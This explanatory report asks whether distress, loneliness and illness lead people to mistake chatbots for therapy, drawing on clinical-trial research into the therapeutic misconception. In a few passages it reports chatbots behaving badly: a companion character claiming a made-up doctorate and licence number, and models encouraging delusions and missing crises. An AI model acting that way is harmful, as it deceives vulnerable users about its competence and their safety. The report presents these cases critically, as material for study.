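# Do distress, loneliness and adolescence make people more likely to mistake chatbots for therapy?

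## What is the therapeutic misconception, and what would it mean to hold it about a chatbot?

The therapeutic misconception is a research participant's mistaken belief that a clinical trial is treatment arranged around their own needs, when its purpose is to answer a scientific question. Researchers in the United States described the mistake among psychiatric patients in 1982, and research ethicists have argued about its definition ever since. More recently, some writers have applied the term to people who confide in chatbots and come to treat the exchange as therapy. Whether distress, loneliness or youth makes this mistake more likely depends heavily on how writers define it.

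### The error in clinical trials

In the early 1980s, the psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth and their colleague Charles Lidz studied consent to psychiatric research. They interviewed people in trials that assigned treatment at random, gave some participants a placebo (an inactive pill) and kept both doctors and patients from knowing who was taking what. *Therapeutic Misconception*, a 2021 Psychiatric News report of a lecture by Appelbaum, describes an interview with a 25-year-old college-educated woman who had joined a comparison of two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She explained the study's purpose correctly, described its three groups without prompting, and knew that assignment would be random. But when the interviewer asked how the researchers would choose her own medication, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She thought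 each person would probably get the medication they needed. She could define "random" as a lottery, but after wondering aloud whether this study worked that way, she concluded that it did not.

She knew the facts but did not apply them to herself. Ethicists call that step appreciation and distinguish it from understanding. A chatbot user may likewise be able to recite the on-screen disclaimer without applying it to their own conversations.

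The misconception matters because research depends on informed consent. According to Horng and Grady (2003), in *Misunderstanding in Clinical Research*, this requires a competent person, adequate information, understanding and a voluntary choice. The misconception undermines the understanding. A treating doctor can change a dose that is not working or is making the patient ill, but a trial's protocol may forbid it, so someone who expects ordinary care misunderstands what they are agreeing to. A trial may wrong even a participant who benefits, if that person lacked information essential to the decision (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007, *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*).

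Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) define the error most clearly, in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*. Participants may believe that the researchers will tailor treatment to them, fail to see that the trial exists mainly to advance knowledge, or expect an unrealistic personal benefit because they misunderstand the method. An unrealistic expectation counts only if it comes from that misunderstanding. A woman who expects to recover because she assumes the doctors won't leave her on a placebo has misunderstood the method, whereas one who understands it but overestimates how often the drug works has made a different error.

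Horng and Grady named that other error therapeutic misestimation, and distinguished both it and the therapeutic misconception from hope. They imagined three patients with advanced colon cancer volunteering for the same phase I trial, an early test that looks for the highest safe dose of a drug. Mark thinks the trial is meant to find out how well the drug will shrink his tumour, and that the research doctors have his best interests in mind. He puts his chance of benefit at 30% or more, while the investigator puts it at 5%, so he holds the misconception and also misestimates. Susan states the purpose correctly and has considered that she might get a dose too low to do anything, but she also puts her chance at 30%, so she only misestimates. Thomas has both the purpose and the odds about right and hopes to be one of the 5%, which is therapeutic optimism.

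Horng and Grady judged that therapeutic misconception is rarely tolerable, misestimation is sometimes tolerable and optimism is always tolerable. Whether misestimation is tolerable depends on the size of the error and how much it matters to the person's life. A cellist who expects a 10% risk of hearing loss when the true risk is 90% has not made a sound choice. They made an exception to their judgment of the misconception for some late-stage trials, which resemble ordinary care so closely that confusing the two makes little difference.

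Researchers draw these lines in different places. Henderson and colleagues, who met in 2005 to work out a common definition, excluded overestimated benefit because a person can overestimate benefit while understanding what research is for. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, use one term for both errors. The narrower definition is much more useful for chatbots.

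Researchers were slow to measure the therapeutic misconception. In *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*, Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012) gave 28 statements to 220 people enrolled in trials at four American medical centres and also interviewed them. They then dropped the statements that fitted the statistical pattern badly, leaving ten. These form the Therapeutic Misconception Scale, which has totals from 10 to 50 and three groups of statements: individualised treatment, benefit, and the purpose of the study. For example, agreeing that the study is there to give each person "the best possible treatment available" raises the score.

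The scale is imprecise for judging any one person. At its best cut-off, it identified 72% of the people whom interviewers had judged to hold the misconception and wrongly flagged 39% of those who did not. Interviewers judged that about half the participants held it, and a score above the cut-off raised the probability only to 65%. The scale is better for comparing groups. Christopher and colleagues treated a gap of five points as meaningful, and they explain a gap of six as two or three answers changing from wrong to right, or as weaker agreement spread over more of the ten items.

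### Jane and her chatbot

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, applied the concept to apps such as Woebot and Wysa. These apps offer exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to notice and test distorted thoughts. They define the misconception as underestimating the restrictions of such a tool and overestimating its ability to give therapeutic support. This definition conflates Mark's error with Susan's, and the problem is visible in their main example.

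Jane, an invented patient, has depression and anxiety, lives far from her therapist and has just lost her job. Her therapist suggests a chatbot that costs $10 a month. It will track Jane's moods, offer CBT when she seems distressed, and send the therapist weekly reports and alerts about any major change. After a month Jane feels better, and she has told the chatbot things she never told her therapist. A couple of months later, a new job brings back her anxiety, and she also has suicidal thoughts. The chatbot asks her to rate her depression, recommends exercises and reading, points her to hotlines and notifies the therapist, who calls. Jane complains that the chatbot's responses were limited and that it could not give her proper care.

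Jane's case seems to fall short of the therapeutic misconception that Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon diagnose. The chatbot did what the therapist had said it would do, including bringing in a human. Jane is disappointed, but a misestimate can cause disappointment as easily as a misconception can, and they write only that she "possibly assumed" the chatbot could replace therapy. They also suggest in passing that the arrangement might serve ends that have little to do with Jane, such as letting therapists monitor more patients and earn more. If Jane believed it was planned wholly around her needs, her mistake would be nearly the same as the one in the 1982 finding.

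They describe four ways people come to hold the misconception, of which marketing is the most concrete. Woebot's makers warned on their website that the app should "not replace clinical care", while also advertising "therapeutic solutions" and remarking that traditional care is not always there when people need it. Such marketing invites a bad inference that Grodniewicz and Hohol (2023), in *Waiting for a digital therapist*, call the efficacy overflow argument: the app draws on CBT, and evidence supports CBT, so evidence supports the app. The conclusion does not follow, because a method that works when an experienced therapist uses it over many sessions may not work when an app applies it.

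People can also come to mistake a chatbot for therapy because they feel they have a relationship with it. Psychologists call the relationship between therapist and client a therapeutic alliance, made up of agreed goals, agreed tasks and a bond. With a chatbot, the alliance exists only on the user's side, but it can be strong. Darcy and colleagues (2021), cited by Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, found users describing Woebot as "a real person that showed concern", although the app reminded them that it was not one.

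The remaining routes, biased design and limits on autonomy, fit the concept less well. If developers train a system on data that leave some groups out, members of those groups may expect help and get poor advice. A user who fails to foresee this fault in the product has misjudged its quality. The concern about autonomy is that a user may feel they are taking charge of their mental health while the app keeps them isolated and does nothing about the lack of accessible care behind their trouble. This may well be true and important, but it is hard to see it as a mistake about what the chatbot is.

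The idea also appears less often in research on chatbots than one might expect. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles on chatbots built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT. Two of its 32 conceptual articles mentioned the therapeutic misconception.

### How far the comparison with trials holds

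In a clinical trial, research competes with the patient's care and sometimes openly overrides it, as when patients are assigned drugs at random. A chatbot has no such protocol, but its maker has commercial purposes. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, a 2026 editorial in a psychiatry and law journal, argues that companies selling general chatbots have an incentive to keep people engaged. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026), an opinion piece that extends the 2023 argument to ChatGPT, contrasts this incentive with a therapist's aim of making the client independent.

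If they are right, a company's interest in engagement does compete with care, but the evidence is less direct than in a trial. A trial's protocol states the competing purpose, while outsiders mostly have to infer how a company weighs engagement against users' welfare. Money alone doesn't distinguish chatbots from therapy, because therapists also charge fees and have some reason to keep a client coming back, though professional duties limit how far they can act on it. So a user who mistakes a chatbot for therapy probably errs more by assuming those duties apply than by overlooking the profit motive.

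Even for trials, it is hard to write a good question about purpose. Henderson and colleagues considered asking participants whether a study aims only to help the people in it, only to help future patients, or both. They agreed that the first answer was wrong but could not agree on which of the others was right. If people were asked the same about a chatbot, "both to help me and to make money" would seem a good answer, certainly for an app that a company built for mental health.

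Henderson and colleagues quote a 2001 report by an American bioethics commission, which held that expecting good clinical care during research is not a misconception. Likewise, it is not a misconception to expect some real help from a chatbot. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental-health treatment. The editorial reports that depressive symptoms fell significantly compared with a waiting list. Grodniewicz and Hohol cite an earlier meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials, which also found that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, particularly in the short term.

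A person who says that a chatbot helps them may be right or wrong. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey in which people found chatbots (mainly ChatGPT) helpful, cautions that feeling helped does not show that a condition has improved. But being wrong about this would be Susan's kind of error, and if we counted it as a therapeutic misconception, we would have to suspect every satisfied user of having one.

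### Four things a user might wrongly believe

The mistaken belief that a chatbot has a therapist's competence, duties, confidentiality or ability to step in can be called the care belief. It is separate from the belief that a chatbot is helpful. Anyone can check each of its four parts against the facts about a particular product at a particular date.

Competence is the part of the misconception closest to misestimation. Someone who thinks a chatbot gives good advice is estimating its quality, but someone who thinks it is a trained therapist has a false belief about its qualifications. Sometimes the chatbot itself encourages that belief. When a reporter for the news site 404 Media asked a character on Meta's AI Studio for its credentials in 2025, the reply included a doctorate, a board certification and a licence number. The quality of advice changes from one model to the next. *Expressing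 stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots of that time encouraged delusions and failed to recognise crises, though later models may do better on such tests. The paper also argues that a therapist needs an identity and a stake in the relationship, and better answers would not supply those.

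A therapist must act in the client's interest and can be sued for malpractice for failing to. Bélisle-Pipon argues that the bond with a chatbot carries no such duty to protect. Seven lawsuits filed in California in 2025 accuse OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of causing severe psychological harm, and courts may decide that companies owe users more than they have so far conceded. But a duty not to sell a dangerous product is much weaker than a therapist's duty to a client.

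Confidentiality is easier to check. The American health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds health-care organisations and the businesses that handle data for them, but Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon note that many mental-health apps fall outside it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT had no legal confidentiality. In interviews for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), some users assumed otherwise. Therapy is not completely confidential either, since therapists may break confidence when a client is in danger or is a danger to others.

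Products differ most in their ability to step in during a crisis. Jane would have been right to believe that her chatbot could summon someone. One of the California complaints alleges that a man asked ChatGPT what would trigger a human review, then described his suicidal plans because he believed that doing so would trigger one, and that he died after no one intervened. No court had ruled on the allegation when Bélisle-Pipon wrote, but he says OpenAI has confirmed that users could not request human review from within ChatGPT. If the account is accurate, the man held a care belief in the strict sense, and he was wrong about the part where a mistake is most dangerous.

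The statements below are invented. Each could come from a person who talks to a general chatbot every night.

| Statement | What it expresses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "It's bound to keep this private, like any therapist, and if I were in danger it would send someone." | Care belief | It credits the chatbot with confidentiality and a power to intervene, and both can be checked. |
| "I know it's just software and nobody is watching, but a month of this will almost certainly cure my depression." | Misestimate | The speaker has the right idea of what the chatbot is and probably the wrong odds. |
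| "It may not do much for me. I'm hoping I'm one of the people it works for." | Hope | Nothing in it is false. |
| "I miss it when I've been offline all day." | Attachment | It reports a feeling and makes no claim about what the chatbot is or owes. |

Someone who says a chatbot "understands me" may be anthropomorphizing it, which means attributing human feelings or understanding to something that is not human, or may just mean that its replies are apt. Neither amounts to believing that the chatbot has a therapist's obligations.

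Research instruments also fail to separate the misconception from related attitudes. Participants in the Therabot trial rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as people rate one with a human therapist, but such a rating is not evidence of a false belief. *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* cites findings that users feel emotionally connected to ChatGPT and credit it with professionalism. Only the finding about professionalism comes close to the competence part of the care belief. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* presents a questionnaire that asks whether chatbots can respond appropriately to emergencies and whether they solve problems better than a therapist. Those items come close to measuring the misconception, but the scale adds them into a general measure of attitudes. The vignette experiment in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary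 warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* measures trust and the risk of overreliance, but a person can trust or rely on a chatbot too much without believing that it has a therapist's duties.

### Kinds of chatbot, and what an amplifier is

Whether a given belief is false depends on the chatbot. Purpose-built mental-health chatbots such as Wysa, and Woebot before it closed, often follow scripts that clinicians helped to write, direct users in crisis to emergency help, and are labelled as a supplement to professional care. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not built as mental-health services, though many people use them as one. Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance or company. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* observes that assistants are meant to give information and solutions, companions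 are meant to act like friends, and a therapist's role differs from both. A companion platform can make these differences less clear by hosting a character that calls itself a therapist.

A finding about one kind of chatbot may not apply to another. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon wrote in 2023 about purpose-built apps, while much of the recent alarm concerns other kinds. Diel and colleagues note that earlier reviews concentrated on clinical tools, often under research conditions, whereas much of the reported harm involves people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

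An amplifier is a condition that makes the same person more likely to hold the misconception, or to hold it more firmly. Distress would be an amplifier if someone who saw a chatbot clearly in an ordinary month came to believe it had a therapist's duties in a bad one. Selection, where distress changes who uses a chatbot, can look the same from outside. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 distressed people take their troubles to a chatbot, and 100 out of 1,000 others do, and that one user in five in each group holds the care belief. There will be 80 mistaken people in the distressed group and 20 in the other, but distress has not amplified the misconception, because users in both groups are equally likely to hold it.

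## Are the sickest and most desperate trial participants the most mistaken?

There is only weak evidence that the sickest people in clinical trials are the most prone to the therapeutic misconception, which is mistaking research for treatment. The idea is plausible, since someone who is in pain and has tried everything else has a strong reason to want a trial to be care. One large interview study links the misconception to poor health, but in several others, schooling and cognitive ability predicted it better than the severity of the illness did. Severely ill people do sometimes have higher hopes, but these are often just optimism. When the hopes are wrong, the person has usually misestimated the chance of benefit rather than mistaken research for treatment.

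### The interviews that support the premise

The best support comes from a project that Lidz, Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso ran at two American medical schools between 1998 and 2000. *Method for a Study of Therapeutic Misconception* (Grisso, 2002) reports that the team approached 263 people who had just volunteered for one of 44 clinical studies, and got usable interviews from 225. The largest groups were in studies of depression (51 people), cancer (38) and heart disease (27). Each interview took 30 to 45 minutes, usually on the day the person signed the consent form and before the study's procedures had begun.

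Scorers then checked each person's answers for two mistaken beliefs. One was that the researchers would adjust treatment to the person's own needs in ways the study's design ruled out. The other was that the person would benefit in a way that was medically impossible or inconsistent with the design. Dunn and colleagues summarise the results in *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument*. They report that 31% were wrong about individualised care, 51% were wrong about benefit, and 62% were wrong about at least one of the two. Older age, less education and worse self-described health were risk factors.

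The link with health is based on participants' descriptions of their own health on a general questionnaire, the SF-36, which covers medical conditions and how well a person is functioning. Someone with arthritis who feels dreadful could score worse on it than someone with cancer who feels fine. The link is therefore with feeling unwell, which is arguably closer to distress than to how far a disease has advanced. The three risk factors also tend to occur together, because older people are on average in poorer health and often had less schooling.

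It is also unclear which error the unwell participants were making. Of the 139 people whom the scorers judged mistaken, 46 held both beliefs and 93 held only one. Based on these counts and the percentages, about half of the 139 were wrong only about benefit, the part of the measure closest to misestimation. Whether a hope counts as unreasonable also depends on the trial. Someone with arthritis who joins a comparison of two approved drugs can reasonably expect some relief, but someone with advanced cancer who expects as much from an early safety trial would count as mistaken. Sicker people could therefore be scored as mistaken more often simply because they join trials that are less likely to help them.

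Much of the misunderstanding in these trials had little to do with who was sickest. In *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2004) asked 155 participants in 40 trials about the risks or disadvantages of taking part. Almost a quarter could name none, even when asked directly. Nearly half mentioned the experimental treatment, usually its side effects, but only 13.5% mentioned any drawback of the research design itself, such as random assignment, placebos or a restrictive protocol. Because about six in seven participants left out these drawbacks, the oversight can't be limited to the most severely ill, though failing to mention a drawback is weaker evidence of misunderstanding than stating a false belief.

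### Schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease

Dunn and colleagues predicted that patients with less education, worse cognition, poorer decision-making capacity or more severe symptoms would hold the misconception more strongly. In the group as a whole, all of these predictions were correct except the one about symptoms.

The 87 participants were aged 50 or over. Fifty-four had schizophrenia and 33 had schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychotic symptoms with those of a mood disorder. A researcher read each person a one-page description of an invented drug trial with three randomly assigned groups, answered questions about it, and then read out six statements for the person to call true or false. All six were about whether the researcher could fit the treatment to the patient, so they measure one part of the misconception fairly directly. Sixty of the 87 missed at least one item. Only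 a little over half knew that the researcher could not choose the drug most helpful to them personally.

People with poorer insight into their illness also made more mistakes. The insight questionnaire measures whether people recognise that they are ill and need treatment. If feeling in need of treatment caused the misconception, we would expect people who recognised their need to make more mistakes, but they made fewer. However, insight may partly reflect a general ability to take in information about oneself, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of feeling in need.

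The schizophrenia subgroup gives the premise some support. Among those 54 people, the ones with worse positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, tended to make more errors (r = 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did those with worse general symptoms (r = 0.38). Dunn and colleagues had set a strict threshold for significance because they were testing many relationships, and only the second result meets it. The general symptom scale covers anxiety and depression but also poor attention and disorientation, so it partly measures cognition.

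The study also included few very ill people. Most participants (89%) were stable outpatients, and their symptoms were mostly mild. Dunn and colleagues note that people who enrol in schizophrenia trials are typically sicker. A weak relationship among people with mild symptoms does not rule out a stronger one among people in an acute episode.

*Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* (Reijula, Pietilä and colleagues, 2017) used a larger sample but a cruder measure. It analysed 681 usable replies to a questionnaire posted to 2,000 members of the Finnish Parkinson Association, combining responses to twelve statements into a misconception score from 0 to 100. With other characteristics held constant, people aged 80 or over scored about 11 points higher than those under 60, and people with an academic degree scored about 13 points lower than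 those with only a basic education. Neither the length of time people had had the disease nor having another chronic illness made a significant difference.

People on three or more Parkinson's drugs scored 5.5 points lower than people on one. Doctors usually add drugs as the disease advances, so if the number of drugs reflects severity, the sicker respondents were less mistaken. The number of drugs may instead reflect how much contact people have had with specialists who explain things to them.

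Several of the twelve statements are about willingness to join a trial rather than false beliefs. For example, people score higher if they agree that they would join a trial only if dissatisfied with their current medication, which is a sensible preference. Desperate patients might also agree with it, so the scale should, if anything, make them look more mistaken than they are. The answers about the purpose of trials are also hard to interpret. About 94% agreed that the essential goal is better treatment for future patients, but only 22% rejected the statement that trials usually aim mainly to find the best medication for participants.

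### Advanced cancer

If the sickest and most desperate participants are the most mistaken, phase I cancer trials should show it most clearly. Most participants have advanced disease that standard treatment no longer controls, and the trials offer them little medical benefit. *A study of motivations and expectations of patients seen in phase 1 oncology clinics* (Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues, 2016) puts the typical response rate at 4% to 20%.

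In 2012, Rebecca Pentz and colleagues reported that 68% of a group of phase I patients held the therapeutic misconception. The wording of the question may account for much of that figure. In *Reassessing the measurement and presence of therapeutic misconception* (2021), Abernethy, Campbell and colleagues, including Pentz, asked 98 similar patients whether their trial was mostly intended to help research or to help them as a person. They then asked what the patients had taken the question to mean. Someone who answers "to help me" may be explaining why they joined, while knowing what the trial is officially for. Only 12 of the 98 clearly held the misconception. Another 24 were unsure what they were being asked, but even if all of them were mistaken, the total would be 37%.

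The sickest patients have the most personal reasons for joining a trial, and a badly worded question will make those reasons look like mistakes. *Hope and meaning-making in phase 1 oncology trials* (Escritt, Mann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 studies with 328 participants and concluded that what patients said more often reflected hope, trust in doctors and a wish to try everything than poor understanding. But in one of the studies, with 14 patients in Sweden, researchers found that participants understood the trial poorly and did hold the misconception.

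Patients can also understand the research and still be too hopeful about themselves, which this report calls misestimation. *Unrealistic optimism poses ethical challenges*, in The ASCO Post, describes early-phase cancer trials in which most participants said they knew the purpose was to gain knowledge, but a significant number showed an optimistic bias.

Weinfurt, Castel and colleagues (2003), in *The correlation between patient characteristics and expectations of benefit*, tested whether sicker patients expect more from treatment. They surveyed 260 people who had enrolled in phase I trials but not yet started treatment, and had doctors rate how well each person was functioning. Patients' expectations that the experimental treatment would control their disease were unrelated to the doctors' ratings. Expectations were higher among people with a better quality of life, stronger religious faith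 or a more optimistic outlook, and among people who were worse with numbers. The quality-of-life finding is the opposite of what we would see if sicker patients expected more, though hopeful people may also rate their lives more favourably.

Dolly and colleagues questioned 396 patients before their first appointment at a London-area phase I clinic, and 301 of them again afterwards. Beforehand, 43% expected their tumour to shrink, and afterwards 47% did. Their hopes persisted even though they had learned practical facts about the trials, with the share who knew they would have to attend weekly rising from half to 93%. After the appointment, 42 patients (14%) expected a cure, and they did not differ significantly from the rest in age, sex or schooling.

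Education seems to predict the misconception but not high expectations of benefit. Less educated people more often held the misconception in the 44-trial interviews, in Dunn's sample and in Finland. *Therapeutic misconception in early phase gene transfer trials* also found that education predicted it, as did the type of disease and what study staff said about the likelihood of benefit. But education did not predict expectations of disease control in Weinfurt's study or of a cure in Dolly's. This would make sense if the misconception is a failure to understand how research works, while high expectations come from temperament and circumstances.

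The gene-transfer result on disease type might seem to favour the premise, but a type of disease is not a degree of severity.

### Depression that nothing has helped

Deep brain stimulation, which sends a current through electrodes implanted in the brain, is an experimental treatment for depression that nothing else has relieved. People who volunteer for it are probably as desperate as any trial participants. In *Nothing to Lose, Absolutely Everything to Gain*, Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2021) interviewed six patients before surgery. Medication, psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy had not worked for any of them.

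The patients' expectations varied widely. One had read the published trials and discussed the alternatives at length with a psychiatrist. Another said that "an expectation and a hope are very different things" and claimed to expect nothing, having learned from earlier treatments that expecting leads to disappointment. A third expected to recover, go back to work and be happy. This patient admitted that this might be overoptimistic, but said it would be impossible to go through with the operation otherwise.

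Thomson and colleagues also describe a study in which Fisher and colleagues interviewed 31 people in two trials of the same treatment. All were capable of consenting. Some held the misconception that the trial's purpose was to help their own mental health, and they underrated the risks and overrated their chances of benefiting. But Fisher and colleagues judged this about as common as in other populations, and concluded that people with treatment-resistant depression are not uniquely susceptible. With 31 participants, they could have missed a moderate difference.

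Thomson and colleagues also describe focus groups and interviews with 15 people who had received brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some recalled that desperation had given them unrealistic expectations. One said, "I could have cared less about the risks." That person may have understood the risks and discounted them, which raises a serious question about consent but isn't the therapeutic misconception.

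In *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics*, Poppe, Lyck and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture among 17 people with treatment-resistant depression who hoped to join trials in Germany. Many saw the trial as a last resort. A few expected a cure, but others expected only small changes and deliberately kept their hopes down. One of the two people the team interviewed again after the trial concluded that their modest expectations had hidden stronger hopes. The interviews averaged 13 minutes, and clinicians who screened people for the trials conducted or sat in on some of them, so applicants had a reason to sound sensible.

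Larger surveys suggest that the effect of depression on hope depends on the treatment. *Under Pressure* (Basedow, Lottes and colleagues, 2025) described a severely depressed patient to 404 people online and asked how much various treatments would help. Respondents expected more from established treatments than from ketamine or psilocybin. But the more depressed respondents were themselves, the better they thought of ketamine and psilocybin. There was no such pattern for psychotherapy or antidepressants.

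*Distinct positive and negative dimensions of psychotherapy treatment expectations* (Wilhelm, Basedow and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite relationship among 102 people already in psychotherapy. The more depressed they were, the less improvement they expected (r = −0.25), and the more they expected to get worse or have side effects. The relationship is modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in expected improvement, and may run in either direction, since people who are still depressed after some time in therapy have evidence that it is not working well for them.

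People may lose faith in treatments they have tried and place their hopes in untried ones, which would fit both results. Neither survey tested this explanation, and their samples and questions differed. Neither measured whether people mistook research for care. But they do show that severe depression does not raise expectations of every treatment.

### Severe illness, desperation and having no options left

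The question conflates severity, desperation and being out of options, which don't always occur together. Severity is how serious the illness is, as measured by the stage of a cancer or a score on a symptom scale, for example. Desperation is a state of mind. Being out of options depends on what medicine can still offer. A woman with an aggressive but curable lymphoma is seriously ill but has an excellent option. A man whose moderate depression has outlasted six drugs may have few options left and still be calm about it. Someone with a painful but treatable condition may be desperate after a week.

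Most of the studies measured severity, or something near it. Dunn and colleagues used symptom scales, Weinfurt and colleagues used doctors' ratings, and the Finnish team had only duration and the number of drugs. The depression interviews included only people who were out of options, so they had no comparison group. Dolly and colleagues came closer to measuring desperation by asking how important the lack of alternatives was, and 56% of those who answered gave it the highest rating. People who had left school before 17 were more likely to give that rating, so a higher rate of misconception among people with no alternatives might be due to their schooling.

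Desperation may also affect what people do more than what they believe. Someone with nothing to lose can understand random assignment and still accept it, because an even chance of getting a new drug is better than none. Their consent may deserve extra scrutiny, but explaining the trial again would not change their decision.

### People who never enrolled

Most of this research studied people who had joined a trial or were about to, and their reasons for joining can distort comparisons between desperate participants and others. Suppose that 1,000 desperate people and 1,000 others hear about a trial, and that 300 in each group wrongly think it is treatment. Among the desperate, 60% join, whether or not they think it is treatment. Among the others, 60% of those who think it is treatment join, but only 10% of those who know it isn't do.

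The trial then enrols 600 desperate people, of whom 180 (30%) are mistaken, and 250 others, of whom 180 (72%) are mistaken. Anyone who interviewed only the participants would conclude that desperation protects people from the misconception, when it has no effect. The distortion reverses if the less desperate volunteers join mainly out of an interest in science, because they will then be unusually well informed and the desperate will seem more mistaken by comparison.

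Screening also removes people. All six of Thomson's patients had obtained approval from a mental health tribunal before surgery, which probably excluded anyone badly confused about what they were agreeing to. The Finnish survey and Dunn's invented trial avoid the problem of enrolment, but nobody answering was counting on the trial to help them. If desperation distorts judgment only when real help seems available, the effect would not have shown up in those two studies.

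### How much of the premise survives

The 44-trial interviews suggest that people who feel unwell may be somewhat more likely to hold the misconception, and severe symptoms may matter in some groups, as they did among Dunn's patients with schizophrenia. But there is little evidence that the sickest and most desperate participants are generally the most mistaken. None of these studies followed the same people as their illness worsened, so they cannot show whether a person becomes more mistaken as they get sicker.

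Researchers should therefore test whether distress makes people more likely to mistake chatbots for therapy, rather than assume it does. A study of distressed users should record their education and how well they understand the product, and should ask separately whether they have anywhere else to turn. Without this information, a difference between distressed and other users would be as hard to interpret as the link with self-rated health in the trials.

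## By what routes could distress or loneliness strengthen the mistake?

Distress and loneliness could make people more likely to mistake a chatbot for therapy in several ways, most of which would apply to clinical trials too. Hope may bias how people read information, strain may stop them from taking it in, and lonely people may see a machine as more human. Chatbots add a route that trials lack, because they reply to users and often agree with them. There is some evidence for parts of these routes, but it doesn't show that they lead people to believe they are receiving care. Distress may also make people more sceptical, which would make the mistake less likely.

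### Hope and the lack of alternatives

A person who badly wants help may read "not a substitute for professional care" as legal small print. Hallowell, Snowdon and colleagues (2016), in *The role of therapeutic optimism in recruitment to a clinical trial*, review the argument that wanting a cure can bias how people interpret information about research. They draw on the bioethicist Lynn Jansen, who distinguishes general optimism from hope about one particular thing. Jansen thinks the second kind, when unrealistic, is the greater threat to consent, because other people can manipulate it. Distress also seems more likely to produce the second kind, since a miserable person may expect little from life and still place all their hope in one treatment.

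The study's own interviews were with 27 midwives and obstetricians who were recruiting women to a trial of a spray for retained placenta. Staff could see within 15 minutes whether the placenta had come away, and their optimism rose or fell accordingly, although nobody had told them who was getting the real drug. Similarly, a chatbot user who feels calmer after each conversation has a reason to stay hopeful, whatever happens to their depression over the following months. But the staff were hoping that a drug would work, which is very different from misunderstanding what a trial is.

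If hope leads people to believe that a chatbot is providing care, their errors should mostly be in the direction they would like. Researchers could test this by showing users a page about a chatbot's privacy, crisis procedures and price, then asking them later what it said. Hopeful users should wrongly remember that the chatbot keeps secrets or can send help, but they should remember the price as well as anyone else.

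Having no alternative could strengthen this bias, because it is painful to think that the only help available isn't really care. It could also lead more people to use chatbots while knowing what they are. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could compare equally distressed users with and without access to a therapist. They would need to record whether each person had ever been in therapy, since someone who hasn't may not know what a therapist owes a client. A clinic that allocated scarce places by lottery would provide a better test. If having no alternative sustains the mistaken belief, the belief should weaken among the winners as soon as they have a place, before they can learn anything from a therapist.

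### Strain, and thinking like a patient

Worry and lack of sleep may leave people less able to pay attention to a disclaimer or apply it to themselves. Like the woman in the 1982 interview, a distressed user might know the relevant fact, in this case that ChatGPT is not a therapist, but fail to connect it with what they type.

Strain, unlike hope, should produce errors in every direction. Strained users should also get the price wrong, and some should fail to notice that an app like Jane's does alert a therapist. The trial evidence fits this route fairly well, since in Dunn's study of schizophrenia, poor cognition predicted errors more consistently than severe symptoms did.

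People may also get every fact about a clinical trial right and still mistake it for treatment. Patients usually come to a trial because they are ill and want to get better, so they interpret what they hear in terms of their own illness. They then see random assignment as an odd feature of their treatment. More facts won't necessarily help, because patients can interpret those the same way unless they start thinking of the trial as an experiment.

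A person may think like a patient in some conversations with a general-purpose chatbot and not in others. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet has no reason to think of it as care, but they might after talking to it for an hour about their divorce. Researchers could test this by asking people the same questions about privacy and emergencies after a work task and after a personal conversation. If even people who aren't distressed make more mistakes after the personal conversation, then the kind of conversation contributes to the mistake. Distress might then matter mainly because distressed people have more personal conversations with chatbots.

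### Loneliness and seeing a person in the machine

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors affect when people anthropomorphize. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to fit the thing in question. The second is the wish to understand and predict what the thing will do, which they call effectance motivation. The third is the desire for social contact, which they call sociality motivation. The theory predicts that people who lack a sense of connection to others will anthropomorphize more.

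Loneliness would strengthen the mistake through the desire for contact. Experiments support this to some extent, and *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* notes that reminding people of their social connections can reduce anthropomorphism. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, lonelier adults anthropomorphized more, but adults with more social ties also anthropomorphized more on the overall measure, contrary to what the theory suggests.

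Distress could strengthen the mistake by increasing people's desire to predict and control things. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues report five studies in which strengthening this motive, for example by making a nonhuman agent seem unpredictable, led people to anthropomorphize more. Someone whose life feels out of control may therefore be quicker to see intentions behind a chatbot's replies, though the studies did not test distress.

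The first factor, knowledge about humans, may be the most relevant to the care belief. A chatbot that asks someone how long they have felt this way sounds like a therapist, so it brings to mind what people know about therapists, including that they keep what clients tell them confidential. This could happen whether or not the person is lonely.

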